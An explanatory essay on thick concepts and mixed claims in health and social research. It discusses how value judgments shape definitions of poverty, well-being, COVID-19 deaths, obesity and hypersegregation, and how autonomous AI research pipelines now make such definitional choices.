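# Thick concepts and mixed claims in health and social research done by AI

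## How values enter research, and what research AI now does

Health and social research use words like disease, well-being and poverty, which both describe a condition and judge it. When we call a household poor, we say something about its money or goods and imply that it has too little. Philosophers call these thick concepts. To measure one, a researcher has to decide what counts as a case of it, which depends partly on a judgment about what matters in people's lives. For most of the history of these fields, human researchers made such decisions within disciplines that had their own conventions and critics. AI researchers, meaning AI systems that choose measures, analyse data and write up findings with little or no human direction, now make some of them too.

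Suppose a government pays a monthly grant to households in some districts. Two years later, a research team compares those districts with others and reports that "the programme cut poverty but did not improve well-being." Before anyone can judge whether this is true, the team has to estimate what the districts would have looked like without the grant, because "cut" is a claim about cause. It also has to decide whether poverty means low income, low spending or a lack of necessities, where to set the threshold, and how to measure well-being.

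Writing "did not improve" also requires a decision. Suppose the team asked people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and estimates that the grant raised the average by 0.1, with a standard error of 0.1. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −0.1 to 0.3. The data are consistent with both no effect and a small gain, so the team has to choose between writing "no improvement" and "no clear answer".

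### The value-free ideal

Some of these decisions look technical and some look moral or political. The value-free ideal is the view that moral and political values should play no part in testing and accepting scientific claims. *Responsible AI for Research*, by Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor, describes the ideal as letting values guide the choice of a research question and the use people make of the results, but not the research in between. Only epistemic values may enter there. These concern how good a theory is as knowledge, and include accuracy, consistency and simplicity. The ideal is attractive because a minister who dislikes grants and a charity that likes them should be able to trust the same estimate equally.

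Values enter research in at least three ways, and some are harder to reconcile with the ideal than others. One is the choice of question, which the ideal allows. That choice still shapes what people learn. For example, a team that never asks who in the household controls the grant money will not find out.

The decision about how much evidence is enough is harder to fit in. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists rarely have certainty, so they must choose a threshold at which to accept a hypothesis, and the right threshold depends on how bad it would be to get the answer wrong. Mussgnug and colleagues give the example of declaring a substance safe for consumption. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, and a little decision theory makes it exact. Let p be the probability that the grant works, a the cost of wrongly accepting that it works, and b the cost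 of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)a and rejecting has an expected cost of pb, so accepting is the better bet when

p > a / (a + b).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If paying for a useless grant is nine times as bad as scrapping a useful one, the threshold is 0.9. Somebody who worries more about families losing a useful grant will set it lower. The survey data do not determine a or b.

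A defender of the ideal can reply that scientists need not accept any claim, because they can report the probability and leave the threshold to the minister. The usual answer, which Mussgnug and colleagues repeat, is that the probability is itself uncertain. Scientists who state a figure accept a claim about the probability, so they must still decide how much evidence is enough. This argument seems to show that values never vanish completely. It shows less about how much they matter, because in a large, clean study most reasonable thresholds will lead to the same conclusion.

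Helen Longino, another philosopher of science, objected to the ideal for a different reason. Epistemic values can conflict, for instance when the simpler of two models fits the data less well, and Longino argued that researchers cannot choose between these values without drawing on social and political ones.

That leaves the definition of terms, which is the subject of this reference. More data shrink the problem of inductive risk, because people with different thresholds reach the same conclusion as p approaches 0 or 1, but more data don't settle disagreements about definitions. Even with a perfect record of every household's income, meals and moods, two people who disagree about what poverty is can still disagree about whether it fell. The team can state its definition and claim only that poverty in that sense fell, which is good practice. But somebody still had to choose the definition,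 and a reader who sees only the word "poverty" in a headline won't know which one was used.

### From the everyday word to the number

The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described in 2001 how researchers get from a word to a number. Researchers start from a background concept, the everyday concept with its several meanings. Out of it they form a systematized concept, the one precise meaning that the study adopts. They then construct an indicator, the score, index or procedure that gives evidence of whether the systematized concept applies, and use it to score actual cases. For the invented finding, with invented figures, the chain might look like this:

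| | Poverty | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Having little money, going without necessities, being shut out of ordinary life | Feeling good, getting what one wants, living well |
| Systematized concept | Spending too little to meet basic needs | Being satisfied with one's life as a whole |
| Indicator | Spending per person in a household survey, against a line of 100 a month | One survey question, answered from 0 to 10 |
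| Scores | 300 of 1,000 households below the line without the grant, 240 with it | Average of 5.1 without the grant, 5.2 with it |

The finding on poverty could change if the team changed only its systematized concept of poverty, from failing to meet basic needs to falling far behind what is usual in one's society, and drew the line at 60% of median spending. If the grant money also flowed through local shops and wages and raised the median from 200 to 220, the line would move from 120 to 132. The number of households below it might then rise from 340 to 345, and on that definition the programme would not have cut poverty. The finding on well-being could change too, because a team that defined well-being as being able to do certain things, such as keep a child in school or get to a clinic, might find that the same families had gained.

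People forget what they spent last month, so a spending survey may be a poor indicator of spending, and better fieldwork can fix that. Adcock and Collier reserved the term measurement validity for whether the indicator and the scores fit the systematized concept, and treated disputes over the concept itself as a separate matter. A study can therefore have excellent measurement validity and still rest on a concept of poverty that many of the people it describes would reject. Values also enter further down the chain, because to set the poverty line at 100, somebody had to decide whether basic needs include a phone or school fees.

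### What AI researchers do in 2026

AI systems now work at several steps in this chain. In development economics, models estimate poverty from satellite images and mobile phone records. The AI supplies an indicator, and people have already decided what it should indicate. Mussgnug and colleagues report that these estimates have rarely been used in practice, and that when aid programmes did use them, the results were not much better than with simple targeting by category.

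Other systems start from published studies. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a large language model (LLM) over 4,452 replication packages, the data and code that authors deposit with an article. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, and for 923 articles it developed a new extension in line with the article's goals and assumptions. These extensions presumably keep the articles' definitions too.

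Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab, uses AI to do every step of research, from choosing a question to finishing the paper. Its premise is that most of the world's policies are never rigorously evaluated. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report in *Verifying the Verifiers* that it generated 1,000 papers between January and April 2026. According to the Social Catalyst Lab's methods description, *Project APE*, the system used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. Eleven other models from seven providers ranked ideas, reviewed drafts and audited code.

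1. A person started it. The blog post *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) lists the questions on the start-up form, which include the policy area, the statistical method, modern or historical data, and the appetite for risk. The agents then proposed research questions of their own and the other models ranked them.
2. The agents downloaded public data, such as surveys, administrative statistics and government records. Nobody collected anything new for a paper. If the data for a question turned out to be missing, the system moved to a different question.
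3. They committed a research plan to a time-stamped record before the analysis, as SourcePulse's *ape-papers by SocialCatalystLab* notes, and then wrote and ran the code, mostly in the statistical language R.
4. They drafted the paper and took it through six stages: an advisor's check, a check of the theory, comments on the tables and figures, comments on the prose, simulated referee reports, and revision. Automatic scans looked for fabricated data.
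5. The paper entered a tournament against other AI papers and against published articles.

For the third step, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott mention a two-way fixed effects regression as the sort of method such a paper might use. In its simplest form it is

y_it = α_i + λ_t + βD_it + ε_it,

where y_it is the outcome in district i and year t, α_i absorbs whatever is constant about a district, λ_t absorbs whatever happened everywhere that year, and D_it is 1 where the grant is running and 0 elsewhere. The last term is random error, and β is the estimated effect of the grant. If poverty fell from 30% to 24% in the grant districts and from 28% to 27% in the others, β is −5 percentage points. Most of the skill goes into making β credible, by arguing that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The definition of poverty sits inside y, and the regression runs equally well whatever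 one puts there.

The dependence on public data probably matters most for definitions. An agent that downloads a poverty rate also adopts the statistical office's poverty line. This is an inference from the system's design, since nobody appears to have counted how often it happens in APE papers. When the measure is left open, the agent has to choose one, and Gao and Xiao (2026) found in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* that this choice can change the result from a rise to a fall.

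Another model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, judged the tournament. It compared papers two at a time without being told which were AI-written, and judged each pair twice with the order swapped. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) lists its five criteria: identification strategy (how the paper separates cause from coincidence), novelty, policy relevance, execution quality and scope. A rating system called TrueSkill used the results to estimate each paper's quality μ and the uncertainty σ of that estimate. It ranked papers by μ − 3σ so that a few lucky wins would not put a paper at the top.

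*Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) reports that in April the 41 human papers averaged 27.8 on that score and the 981 AI papers averaged 12.3. AI papers scored higher in crowded areas of economics. The human papers did not show this pattern, but 41 is a small sample, and the judge may give familiar topics higher scores. None of the five criteria covers how a paper defines its outcome, so a paper with a sound regression could presumably score well without defending its measure of poverty.

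The project has since tried to check the papers for errors. *The Economist*, quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026), reported that an AI verifier found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of the 1,000. The magazine also had a verification firm examine 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026, and one in ten had a grave error. The two checks used different methods, so their error rates can be compared only roughly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that verifiers miss more errors when a paper contains several, which would make 842 an undercount, while false alarms would inflate the count. The project warns in a disclaimer, quoted in the catalogue entry *Project APE* (2026), that nobody has peer-reviewed the papers and that policymakers should not rely on them.

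These checks work on claims that have a ground truth, for example that the data came from the source the paper names or that the p-value was 0.02. A verifier could also detect when a paper states one definition of poverty but uses another. It has no comparable ground truth for whether the stated definition is a good one.

Other systems need even less input at the start. The Harvard economist Jason Furman built one called Paperwright in August 2026. His *AI-Generated Economics Papers* (2026) explains that someone types a topic, often a single line, and Claude does the rest unattended. One of the resulting papers dates the arrival of the first data center in each of 182 US counties and finds no detectable change in residential electricity prices over the next six years (−0.4 log points, roughly −0.4%, with a standard error of 0.7). Price is not a thick concept, though economists may disagree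 about how to average it. If the prompt had asked about energy poverty instead, Claude would have had to find a definition that the prompt did not contain.

Short prompts may also steer the choice of question more than their length suggests. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports that the kind of research a similar system produced changed with the one or two sentences that set the research area. That observation comes from development runs, so it is only suggestive.

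An early example in health research is data-to-paper, a system that Roy Kishony's group at the Technion in Israel presented in 2024. Given only an annotated dataset, its LLM agents raised a hypothesis, planned and coded the analysis, and wrote the paper. One of its datasets came from a yearly telephone survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Respondents report whether a doctor has told them they have diabetes, and they rate their general health on a five-point scale from excellent to poor. A person whose diabetes is well controlled may well answer "excellent". An agent that uses the data to write about who is healthy has to decide whether to count that person as healthy, and the data do not determine the answer.

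## Thick concepts

A thick concept both describes and evaluates. The idea comes from ethics, where the standard examples include cruel, courageous, generous, selfish, tactful and rude. Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right, wrong and ought, evaluate with little or no description.

If a friend tells you that Ana did something bad, you learn almost nothing about what she did. It could have been a bank robbery or a forgotten birthday. If the friend says that Ana did something selfish, you learn that she put her own interests ahead of someone else's and that your friend disapproves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses the same word to show that not just any bad act can count as selfish.

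The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He took the word "thick" from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who had taken it from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, a thick description of what people do includes their intentions, as when we say that a boy winked and not merely that his eyelid closed. Williams also required evaluation, which Ryle and Geertz had not. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains, he held that thick concepts are both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Whether an act was courageous depends on facts, such as whether there was any danger. If it was courageous, that is usually a reason to admire it.

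Williams also thought that many thick concepts belong to particular societies. "Chaste" has a point only within a certain kind of sexual morality, and some societies may have no such concept. This probably matters for surveys, because respondents may not share the thick concepts of the people who wrote the questions.

The line between thick and thin may not be sharp. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler objected to Williams in 1987 that many concepts, including justice, fairness, autonomy and well-being, fit neither group well. They have less descriptive content than cruelty and more than goodness. That may be one reason researchers have so much freedom in defining well-being, since a word with little descriptive content rules out few definitions.

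### Vague, contested and dual-character concepts

A vague term has borderline cases. "Tall" is vague because no exact height separates tall people from the rest, but calling someone tall is not normally praise. A cut-off removes the vagueness but can leave an evaluation in place, as a term from American sociology shows.

Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton coined "hypersegregation" in 1989 for cities where a minority lives apart from the majority in several ways at once. They distinguished five ways: the group may be unevenly spread, have little contact with the majority, occupy a small area, live close to the city centre, or live in neighbourhoods that cluster together. Each is measured by an index from 0 to 1, and a group is hypersegregated if it scores at least 0.6 on at least four of the five. Although this definition is precise, Risjord, Khalifa and Millson (2025), in *Thick Concepts and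 Impartiality*, treat hypersegregation as a paradigm of a thick concept, because Massey and Denton developed it with the harms of segregation in mind and used it to argue that Black Americans were at a distinct disadvantage.

In the 1950s the philosopher W. B. Gallie described essentially contested concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice. People argue endlessly about the proper use of these concepts, and each side has reasons that the other cannot easily dismiss. Essentially contested concepts are also evaluative, so they overlap heavily with thick concepts. But people can share a thick concept without much dispute. For example, hardly anybody doubts that torturing a cat for fun is cruel. Poverty is probably both thick and contested.

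Dual-character concepts also have a descriptive and an evaluative side, but the two sides are independent. Someone who makes sculptures for a living is an artist in one sense, even if they don't care about the work. In another sense, only a person who lives up to the ideals of art is an artist, whether or not they earn anything from it. "Rude" is different, because there is no second sense in which a person who shows everyone respect is rude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a simpler explanation, that words like "artist" have two related meanings.

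### Can the description and the evaluation come apart?

If a researcher could split "poor" into a plain description and a judgment that the condition is bad, they could use the description and leave the judgment to readers. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether this is possible.

R. M. Hare thought that the description in a thick concept could be separated from the evaluation. In 1958 Philippa Foot had argued that anyone who accepts that an act caused offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it was rude, and so must condemn it. Hare replied with the example of a slur for Germans. Accepting that someone is German doesn't commit anyone to contempt for them, and people who reject the contempt use the neutral word. Few thick words have a neutral equivalent, but Hare thought that we could make one, for instance by saying "rude" in a tone that cancels the criticism.

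Simon Blackburn argued that to criticise people's concepts, we need to be able to separate their descriptive and evaluative parts. His example was "cute" as a word for adult women. On his account, people who use it respond to a childlike, unthreatening appearance with admiration or envy. A critic who wants to say that this appearance doesn't deserve that response has to be able to talk about the two separately. Defenders of inseparability can accept that "cute" has something to do with a childlike appearance and still deny that any such appearance makes it appropriate to admire an adult.

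John McDowell gave the best-known argument for their side in 1981. Suppose that "chaste" means some description D plus approval, and that D alone picks out everything that people in a certain community call chaste. Then an outsider could learn D without any idea of why anyone cares about chastity, and use it to predict what the community would say about new cases, such as a widow who remarries or a flirtatious letter. McDowell thought that no such outsider could do this. If that is right, there is no such D. Williams agreed, and added that an anthropologist must grasp the community's values in imagination but need not share them.

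Hare answered that an outsider could watch the community, notice what the chaste cases have in common, and apply "chaste" to new cases. McDowell's followers reply that only someone who understands the evaluation can see what the cases have in common. They can point out that nobody has managed to say what all cruel acts share without using "cruel" or a close synonym. But "furniture" is also hard to define, and it isn't evaluative. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* argues similarly that general factors, with no special link to evaluation, can explain why such descriptions are hard to find.

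There is a stronger reply, which grants McDowell the outsider's failure. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed in 2009 that to call a distribution just is to say roughly this:

1. The distribution is good.
2. It has certain features, as a distribution, that make any distribution with those features good.
3. The word "just" does not specify which features these are.

The analysis uses only the thin concept "good" and a description of the general type of thing in question. An outsider still cannot predict what people will call just, because that requires a view about which features make a distribution good. An inseparabilist can ask how anybody could find those features without already having the concept of justice, and that question seems to be open. Still, the analysis shows that McDowell's argument doesn't establish inseparability on its own. It is less helpful to a researcher who hoped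 to use the descriptive part alone, because that part doesn't determine which cases the concept covers.

In *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, Pekka Väyrynen rejects a standard view, shared by many people on both sides of the debate, that the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning. A speaker who sees nothing good in sexual restraint, and so avoids saying "Isolde is chaste", will also avoid "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?". This is odd if approval is part of what "chaste" asserts, because denying a claim or asking about it doesn't normally commit anyone to its content. Väyrynen concludes that the approval is a background assumption of the conversation. Most people who use the word approve of chastity, and everyone knows this, so listeners assume the speaker approves too. On this view, one can say "whether or not it's a good thing, Isolde is chaste" without contradiction.

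Kyle defends the standard view in *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?*. Just as "not happy" tends to suggest unhappy, "not chaste" tends to suggest unchaste, a word that someone who objects to "chaste" also rejects. Asking whether Isolde is chaste treats it as a live possibility, which someone who thinks nothing deserves the word won't do. The standard view also neatly explains why "that was cruel, and not bad in any way" sounds like a contradiction.

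In *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, Willemsen and Reuter presented what they call the first empirical study of whether speakers can separate the two parts. In a later study (2021), they found that people object when a speaker uses a thick word and then directly takes back the evaluation. Taking back the criticism in "rude" or "selfish" was harder than taking back the praise in "friendly" or "courageous". Väyrynen, who has a side in the dispute, warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this doesn't vindicate the standard view, since an indirect phrase like "whether or not it's a good thing" may still work. The warning seems fair because the study tested only direct retractions.

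The dispute probably matters less for research than its length suggests. If Väyrynen is right, "poverty fell" may be purely descriptive, but readers will still take it as good news.

### Anderson's definition for science

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher who has written a good deal on values in science, gave a definition in 2002 that philosophers of science often cite. A concept is thickly evaluative if it meets three conditions:

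- Empirical facts guide its application.
- It licenses normative inferences, meaning conclusions about what is good or bad or what somebody ought to do.
- Interests and values guide its extension, the set of things it applies to. What these things share is their relation to some common interest or value.

Weeds are an everyday example of the last condition. They have no botanical feature in common, and gardeners group them together because they are unwanted where they grow. Similarly, Massey and Denton treated closeness to the city centre as a form of segregation partly because minorities there lived in the oldest and worst housing. If city centres had been the best places to live, they would presumably have had no reason to count living near them as segregation.

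Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, points out that Anderson's definition is weaker than the usual one in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies moral language and thought. Most metaethicists take a thick concept to have evaluative content of its own. Under Anderson's definition, the content can be wholly descriptive, as long as people had evaluative reasons for defining the concept one way and not another. Lewens finds the same feature in Anna Alexandrova's definition of a mixed claim, an empirical claim in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. Lewens tests the point on two public health measures.

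### Deaths from COVID-19

In April 2020 Public Health England (PHE), then the government's public health agency, had to decide how to count COVID-19 deaths each day. It counted everyone in England who had tested positive and later died, of any cause and after any length of time. Officials wanted to be sure not to underestimate the number, according to PHE's own account, *Behind the headlines* (2020), which carries the name of its successor, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA).

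By the summer, this meant that the total included people who had recovered in the spring and then died of something else. In August the four UK nations agreed on a daily count of deaths within 28 days of a first positive test. PHE added a weekly figure for deaths within 60 days, plus any later ones with COVID-19 on the death certificate. The Office for National Statistics was already publishing a separate count based on certificates alone. The table applies each rule to three invented people. The certificate count assumes that a doctor identified the cause of death correctly.

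| Rule | Killed in a car crash 100 days after a positive test | Died of COVID-19 40 days after a positive test | Died of COVID-19 without a test | England's total, August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any death after a positive test | Counted | Counted | Not counted | 42,072 |
| Death within 28 days | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | 36,695 |
| Death within 60 days, or later with COVID-19 on the certificate | Not counted | Counted | Not counted | 40,404 |
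| COVID-19 on the certificate | Not counted | Counted | Counted | Higher than the other three |

The new definition of deaths changed the count most in months with few new infections. Heneghan and Oke (2020), in *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths*, calculated that it reduced the July count from 2,086 to 574.

"COVID-19 death" is not thick on the metaethical definition. A statement that 574 people died within 28 days of a positive test reports dates and test results. Nearly everyone thinks the deaths were bad, but the phrase doesn't evaluate them, just as "earthquake" doesn't evaluate an earthquake. Lewens argues that the concept satisfies Anderson's definition because test results guide its application, a high count supports conclusions about preventive measures, and concern for public health led officials to define it broadly. The evidence for the officials' motive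 is a remark by John Newton, then PHE's director of health improvement, that PHE had originally chosen its method "to avoid underestimating deaths caused by the virus". The remark also appears in the UK government's *New UK-wide methodology agreed to record COVID-19 deaths* (2020).

That remark explains only the first count, however, and PHE had other reasons for the 28-day rule. It wanted a figure that would follow the recent course of the epidemic, and it found that 88% of the 41,598 deaths it examined had occurred within 28 days of a positive test. PHE still had to choose a limit, because no agreed cut-off existed. Researchers at the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine had asked for 21 days. Of the deaths that a 28-day limit excluded, 54% had COVID-19 on the certificate. A shorter limit would have excluded even more deaths that doctors had attributed to the virus, and a longer one would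 have included more deaths unrelated to it.

These are errors in estimating how many people the virus killed. PHE called its first count "only an approximation" of that number. In Adcock and Collier's terms, the 28-day rule is an indicator, and the value judgment concerns which errors to risk, much as it does when scientists decide how much evidence is enough. Better information about causes of death would shrink the disagreement, and something like this happened later. *Comparison of two COVID-19 mortality measures used during the pandemic response* (Seghezzo et al., 2024) matched 175,325 deaths within 28 days of a positive test to death certificates and found COVID-19 listed on 82.6% of the certificates. UKHSA's *Changes to the way we report on COVID-19 deaths* (2023) names certificates as the primary measure because the two counts had diverged. Anderson's definition therefore fits this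 case only loosely, since values influenced the count much more than they influenced the idea of dying from COVID-19. An AI researcher that downloads the 28-day series under the label "COVID-19 deaths" still adopts PHE's choice about which errors to risk.

### Obesity as a body mass index over 30

Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres:

BMI = w / h².

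For someone 1.70 m tall, a BMI of 30 corresponds to 30 × 1.70² = 86.7 kg. This calculation involves no value judgement, but the reason for setting a cut-off at 30 does. In a passage that Lewens quotes, a World Health Organization expert consultation explained in 2004 that a cut-off should identify people whose risk of "an undesirable health state" is high enough for doctors or health authorities to intervene. Setting one therefore requires judging what risk is high, which states are undesirable, and when intervention is warranted.

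More data would not settle these questions. Suppose everyone accepts that the ten-year risk of some disease is 4% at a BMI of 25, 8% at 30 and 15% at 35 (invented figures). People could still disagree about whether 8% is high enough to justify treatment, given what the treatment costs and how it feels to be told you are obese. And if another population reached 8% risk at a BMI of 27, the consultation's purpose would be a reason to draw the line at 27 there. The people above the line are grouped together by a risk that somebody cares about, so Anderson's definition fits obesity much better than it fits COVID-19 deaths.

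Whether obesity is also thick in the metaethical sense depends on the wording. "A BMI over 30" is not thick. "Obese" in ordinary conversation usually conveys that something is wrong, but "whether or not it's a bad thing, Tom is obese" sounds acceptable, like the sentence about Isolde. This suggests that Väyrynen's account may work for "obese". "Tom is obese and perfectly healthy" is harder to judge. Some people will hear a contradiction and others won't, and recent proposals to redefine obesity depend partly on who is right.

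Lewens would place the value judgment in the choice of cut-off and treat the defined term as purely descriptive. Risjord and colleagues agree that a technical definition picks out a value-free set of cases, but they think a concept's meaning includes the normative conclusions it licenses. On their view, a doctor who defines obesity as a BMI over 30 and then infers from "obese" that the patient needs help is still using a thick concept. This seems closer to how people use the word. Most readers will be alarmed by a report that obesity rose by three percentage points, but not by a report that the share of adults with a BMI over 30 rose by the same amount, even if both are based on the same data.

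## Mixed claims, and whether values help to justify them

"The grant improved well-being" is a claim about cause and effect, and one of the two things it relates is a thick concept. This makes it what Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls a mixed claim. On her definition, a hypothesis is mixed if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a supposed causal or statistical relation.
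2. The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment about the nature of that variable.

Prudential judgments are about what is good for the person whose life it is, and they matter most in research on well-being. Epistemic values, such as simplicity, don't make a claim mixed.

One of her examples is "Living in East Saint Louis harms health", which relates an ordinary variable, where someone lives, to a thick one. In "Unemployment negatively impacts well-being" both variables are thick, because counting someone as unemployed requires a view of when being out of work is involuntary. Psychologists have also published the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being.

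Researchers can make a mixed claim without noticing. Some choose a life satisfaction questionnaire because they think it reflects well-being better than the alternatives. Others use it because everybody in their research programme does, and so adopt the judgment of its founders. Alexandrova counts the claims of both groups as mixed. An AI researcher that relies on a downloaded score also makes a mixed claim.

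She also goes through six other ways in which values enter science, to show that mixed claims are different from all of them. In a study of commuting they might look like this:

- People pay for the study because they think knowledge is worth having.
- A transport ministry picks the topic because it cares about commuters.
- The researchers ask participants for consent.
- The data fit two explanations equally well, that commuting makes people miserable and that miserable people end up with long commutes. The researchers prefer the one that suits their politics.
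- The researchers ask for unusually strong evidence because a mistake would lead to a very expensive railway.
- A researcher who hates cars invents some of the data.

Even if we took away all six, the researchers would still have to decide whether someone who is satisfied with life but irritable every morning has high well-being.

The philosopher Hugh Lacey distinguishes neutrality from impartiality. A claim is neutral if it neither presupposes nor supports moral or political value judgments. Scientists are impartial if such judgments play no part in whether they accept or reject the claim. Mixed claims are not neutral, but philosophers disagree about whether scientists can test them impartially.

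### Publishing only the description

Ernest Nagel thought that science could avoid the problem. In *The Structure of Science* (1961) he agreed that words like "cruelty" are evaluative, and that the evaluation may be hard to remove in practice. But he distinguished two kinds of judgment. When we appraise something, we endorse an ideal and judge whether the thing meets it. When we characterise it, we judge only how far it has the features that a given ideal requires. In Nagel's example of anaemia, a physiologist can report that an animal has fewer red blood cells than some standard requires, without saying that the animal is in a bad state or that the standard is a good one.

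Alexandrova turns this into a recipe, in which scientists replace each mixed claim with a conditional. "Happiness is not always good for well-being" becomes "If well-being is good functioning across many domains and over a whole life, then happiness can impede it." The finding about the grant becomes "If well-being is satisfaction with life, the grant raised it by 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.1." The scientist doesn't assert the "if" part, so someone with a different view of well-being can accept the whole sentence. The recipe needs only a stipulated definition, so nobody has to find the descriptive core of the everyday word, which McDowell thought impossible.

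The translation loses no empirical content. The estimate and its standard error are unchanged, and other people can check them as before. The translation may also make the result more useful. Holroyd, in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, an essay in a student journal, gives the example of an economist who finds that class correlates with lifetime savings. "Class" can mean a person's occupation, their family background, or the class they say they belong to. If the economist writes "if class is self-identification, then it correlates with savings", a colleague who thinks of class as occupation is less likely to misuse the result and may also test the other definitions. If occupation turned out to correlate more strongly, that would be a clue about why class and savings are correlated.

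What does go missing is the answer to the question that people asked. The government wanted to know whether the grant made people's lives better, and a conditional tells this only to readers who accept its "if" part. "If well-being is height, the grant did not improve it" is probably true, and it is as free of appraisal as the other conditionals. Nobody would publish it, because somebody has to judge which definitions are worth a conditional. Alexandrova considers three ways in which a follower of Nagel might keep scientists out of that judgment:

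- **Use the community's own definition.** People in one community disagree about well-being, and any rule for settling their disagreement is itself a value judgment.
- **Test every definition.** Psychologists have three main ones, but there are others, including well-being as knowledge of God. When cause and effect are both thick, as in "poverty lowers well-being", three definitions of each already give nine conditionals.
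- **Let philosophers or voters choose.** Value judgments come up all through a study and not only at the start. Someone who defines well-being as authentic happiness also has to say what makes happiness authentic. Scientists also learn about values by learning facts. Developmental psychologists think attachment is crucial to children's well-being because they know what happened to orphans who grew up in institutions.

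Alexandrova's point about what scientists know is weaker than the rest of her argument. As Holroyd replies, the psychologists can argue for their definition in the body of the article and still state the finding as a conditional. He agrees with her main point that conditionals move the value judgment to the choice of definition rather than remove it. He thinks scientists should write conditionals anyway, which seems sensible, at least where people disagree about the word.

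The philosopher Uwe Peters has defended Nagel's side by suggesting that scientists may choose their definitions before science begins, which would leave the science itself free of values. Holroyd finds this odd, because scientists make the choice as part of their work and nobody else seems to make it for them.

### The argument that values must help to justify a mixed claim

Some philosophers go further. In 2022 Kevin Elliott wrote that where a field uses concepts of this kind, good reasoning requires scientists to appeal partly to moral and political values when they assess hypotheses. Risjord and colleagues fill in the steps:

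1. The descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept blend, so that nobody can fully separate them.
2. If the parts of a concept blend, then an appeal to the values in it must be part of the justification of any mixed claim that uses it.
3. So an appeal to those values must be part of the justification of every mixed claim.

Someone who sides with Hare will stop at step 1. Step 2 is tempting because we need to know which lives count as going well to find out whether well-being rose. On Anderson's definition, values guide which cases a thick concept covers, so it is easy to conclude that a researcher must rely on values to tell whether the claim is true.

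The conclusion would be a problem for anyone who hopes that research can settle questions, because people with different values would get different bodies of results. A minister who disliked the researchers' view of poverty could dismiss the finding that poverty fell, and no data could change the minister's mind.

Risjord and colleagues trace the recent popularity of this idea to Alexandrova, but her own view is milder. She rejects strict impartiality, on which values must never affect what scientists accept, because a definition rules out some findings in advance. Psychologists who measure life satisfaction cannot find that someone who complains constantly is doing well. Those who measure only pleasant and unpleasant feelings cannot find that a tortured artist's life is going well, however wholeheartedly the artist endorses it. So she proposes a weaker rule. Once researchers have made all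 the value decisions about measures, methods and how much evidence they require, moral and political values should play no further role in whether they accept the hypothesis. She calls this rule important and perhaps necessary, but objects that it doesn't help anyone make the earlier decisions well.

### Hypersegregation

Risjord and colleagues accept step 1 and reject step 2. They argue that a definition fixes what would make a claim true, while an indicator gives evidence about whether it is true. One sign of the difference is that a study can't use two rival definitions of the same concept at once, but it can use several indicators, just as a nurse can check a temperature with two thermometers. Values help to settle the definition, but on their view this doesn't affect the indicators.

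Their test case is hypersegregation, a high score on at least four of five dimensions of segregation. Sociologists had studied segregation for decades with only the everyday word for it. In 1928 Thomas Woofter drew two maps of each city he studied. One marked the areas where most residents were Black, and the other had a dot for every 100 Black residents. Later researchers would say that the maps showed evenness and concentration, but Woofter had no separate terms for them. From the 1930s on, researchers proposed one mathematical index after another. In 1955 Otis and Beverly Duncan showed that the dissimilarity index contained most of the information in the others, and that index was the standard for about 20 years.

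When that agreement broke down, Massey and Denton compared 20 indices. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measures that vary together, and found five groups. This was evidence that segregation has five forms, but it didn't require anyone to count all five as segregation. Massey and Denton did so partly because of the harms involved, and picked one preferred index for each.

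For evenness they chose the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ |x_i/X − y_i/Y|.

Here x_i is the number of minority residents in neighbourhood i and X is their number in the whole metropolitan area. The terms y_i and Y are the same for the majority, which in this research means non-Hispanic white residents. The sum runs over all neighbourhoods. Take an invented area with four of them:

| Neighbourhood | Minority residents | Majority residents | x_i/X | y_i/Y | Difference |
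|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 400 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,200 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 200 | 2,800 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 100 | 3,600 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

Half of 1.30 is 0.65. According to the Census Bureau's *Measures of Residential Segregation*, this means that 65% of the minority residents, or 1,300 people, would have to move for every neighbourhood to have the same mix as the whole area. Since 0.65 is above 0.6, the group is highly segregated on evenness. To be hypersegregated, it would also need to reach 0.6 on three of the other four dimensions.

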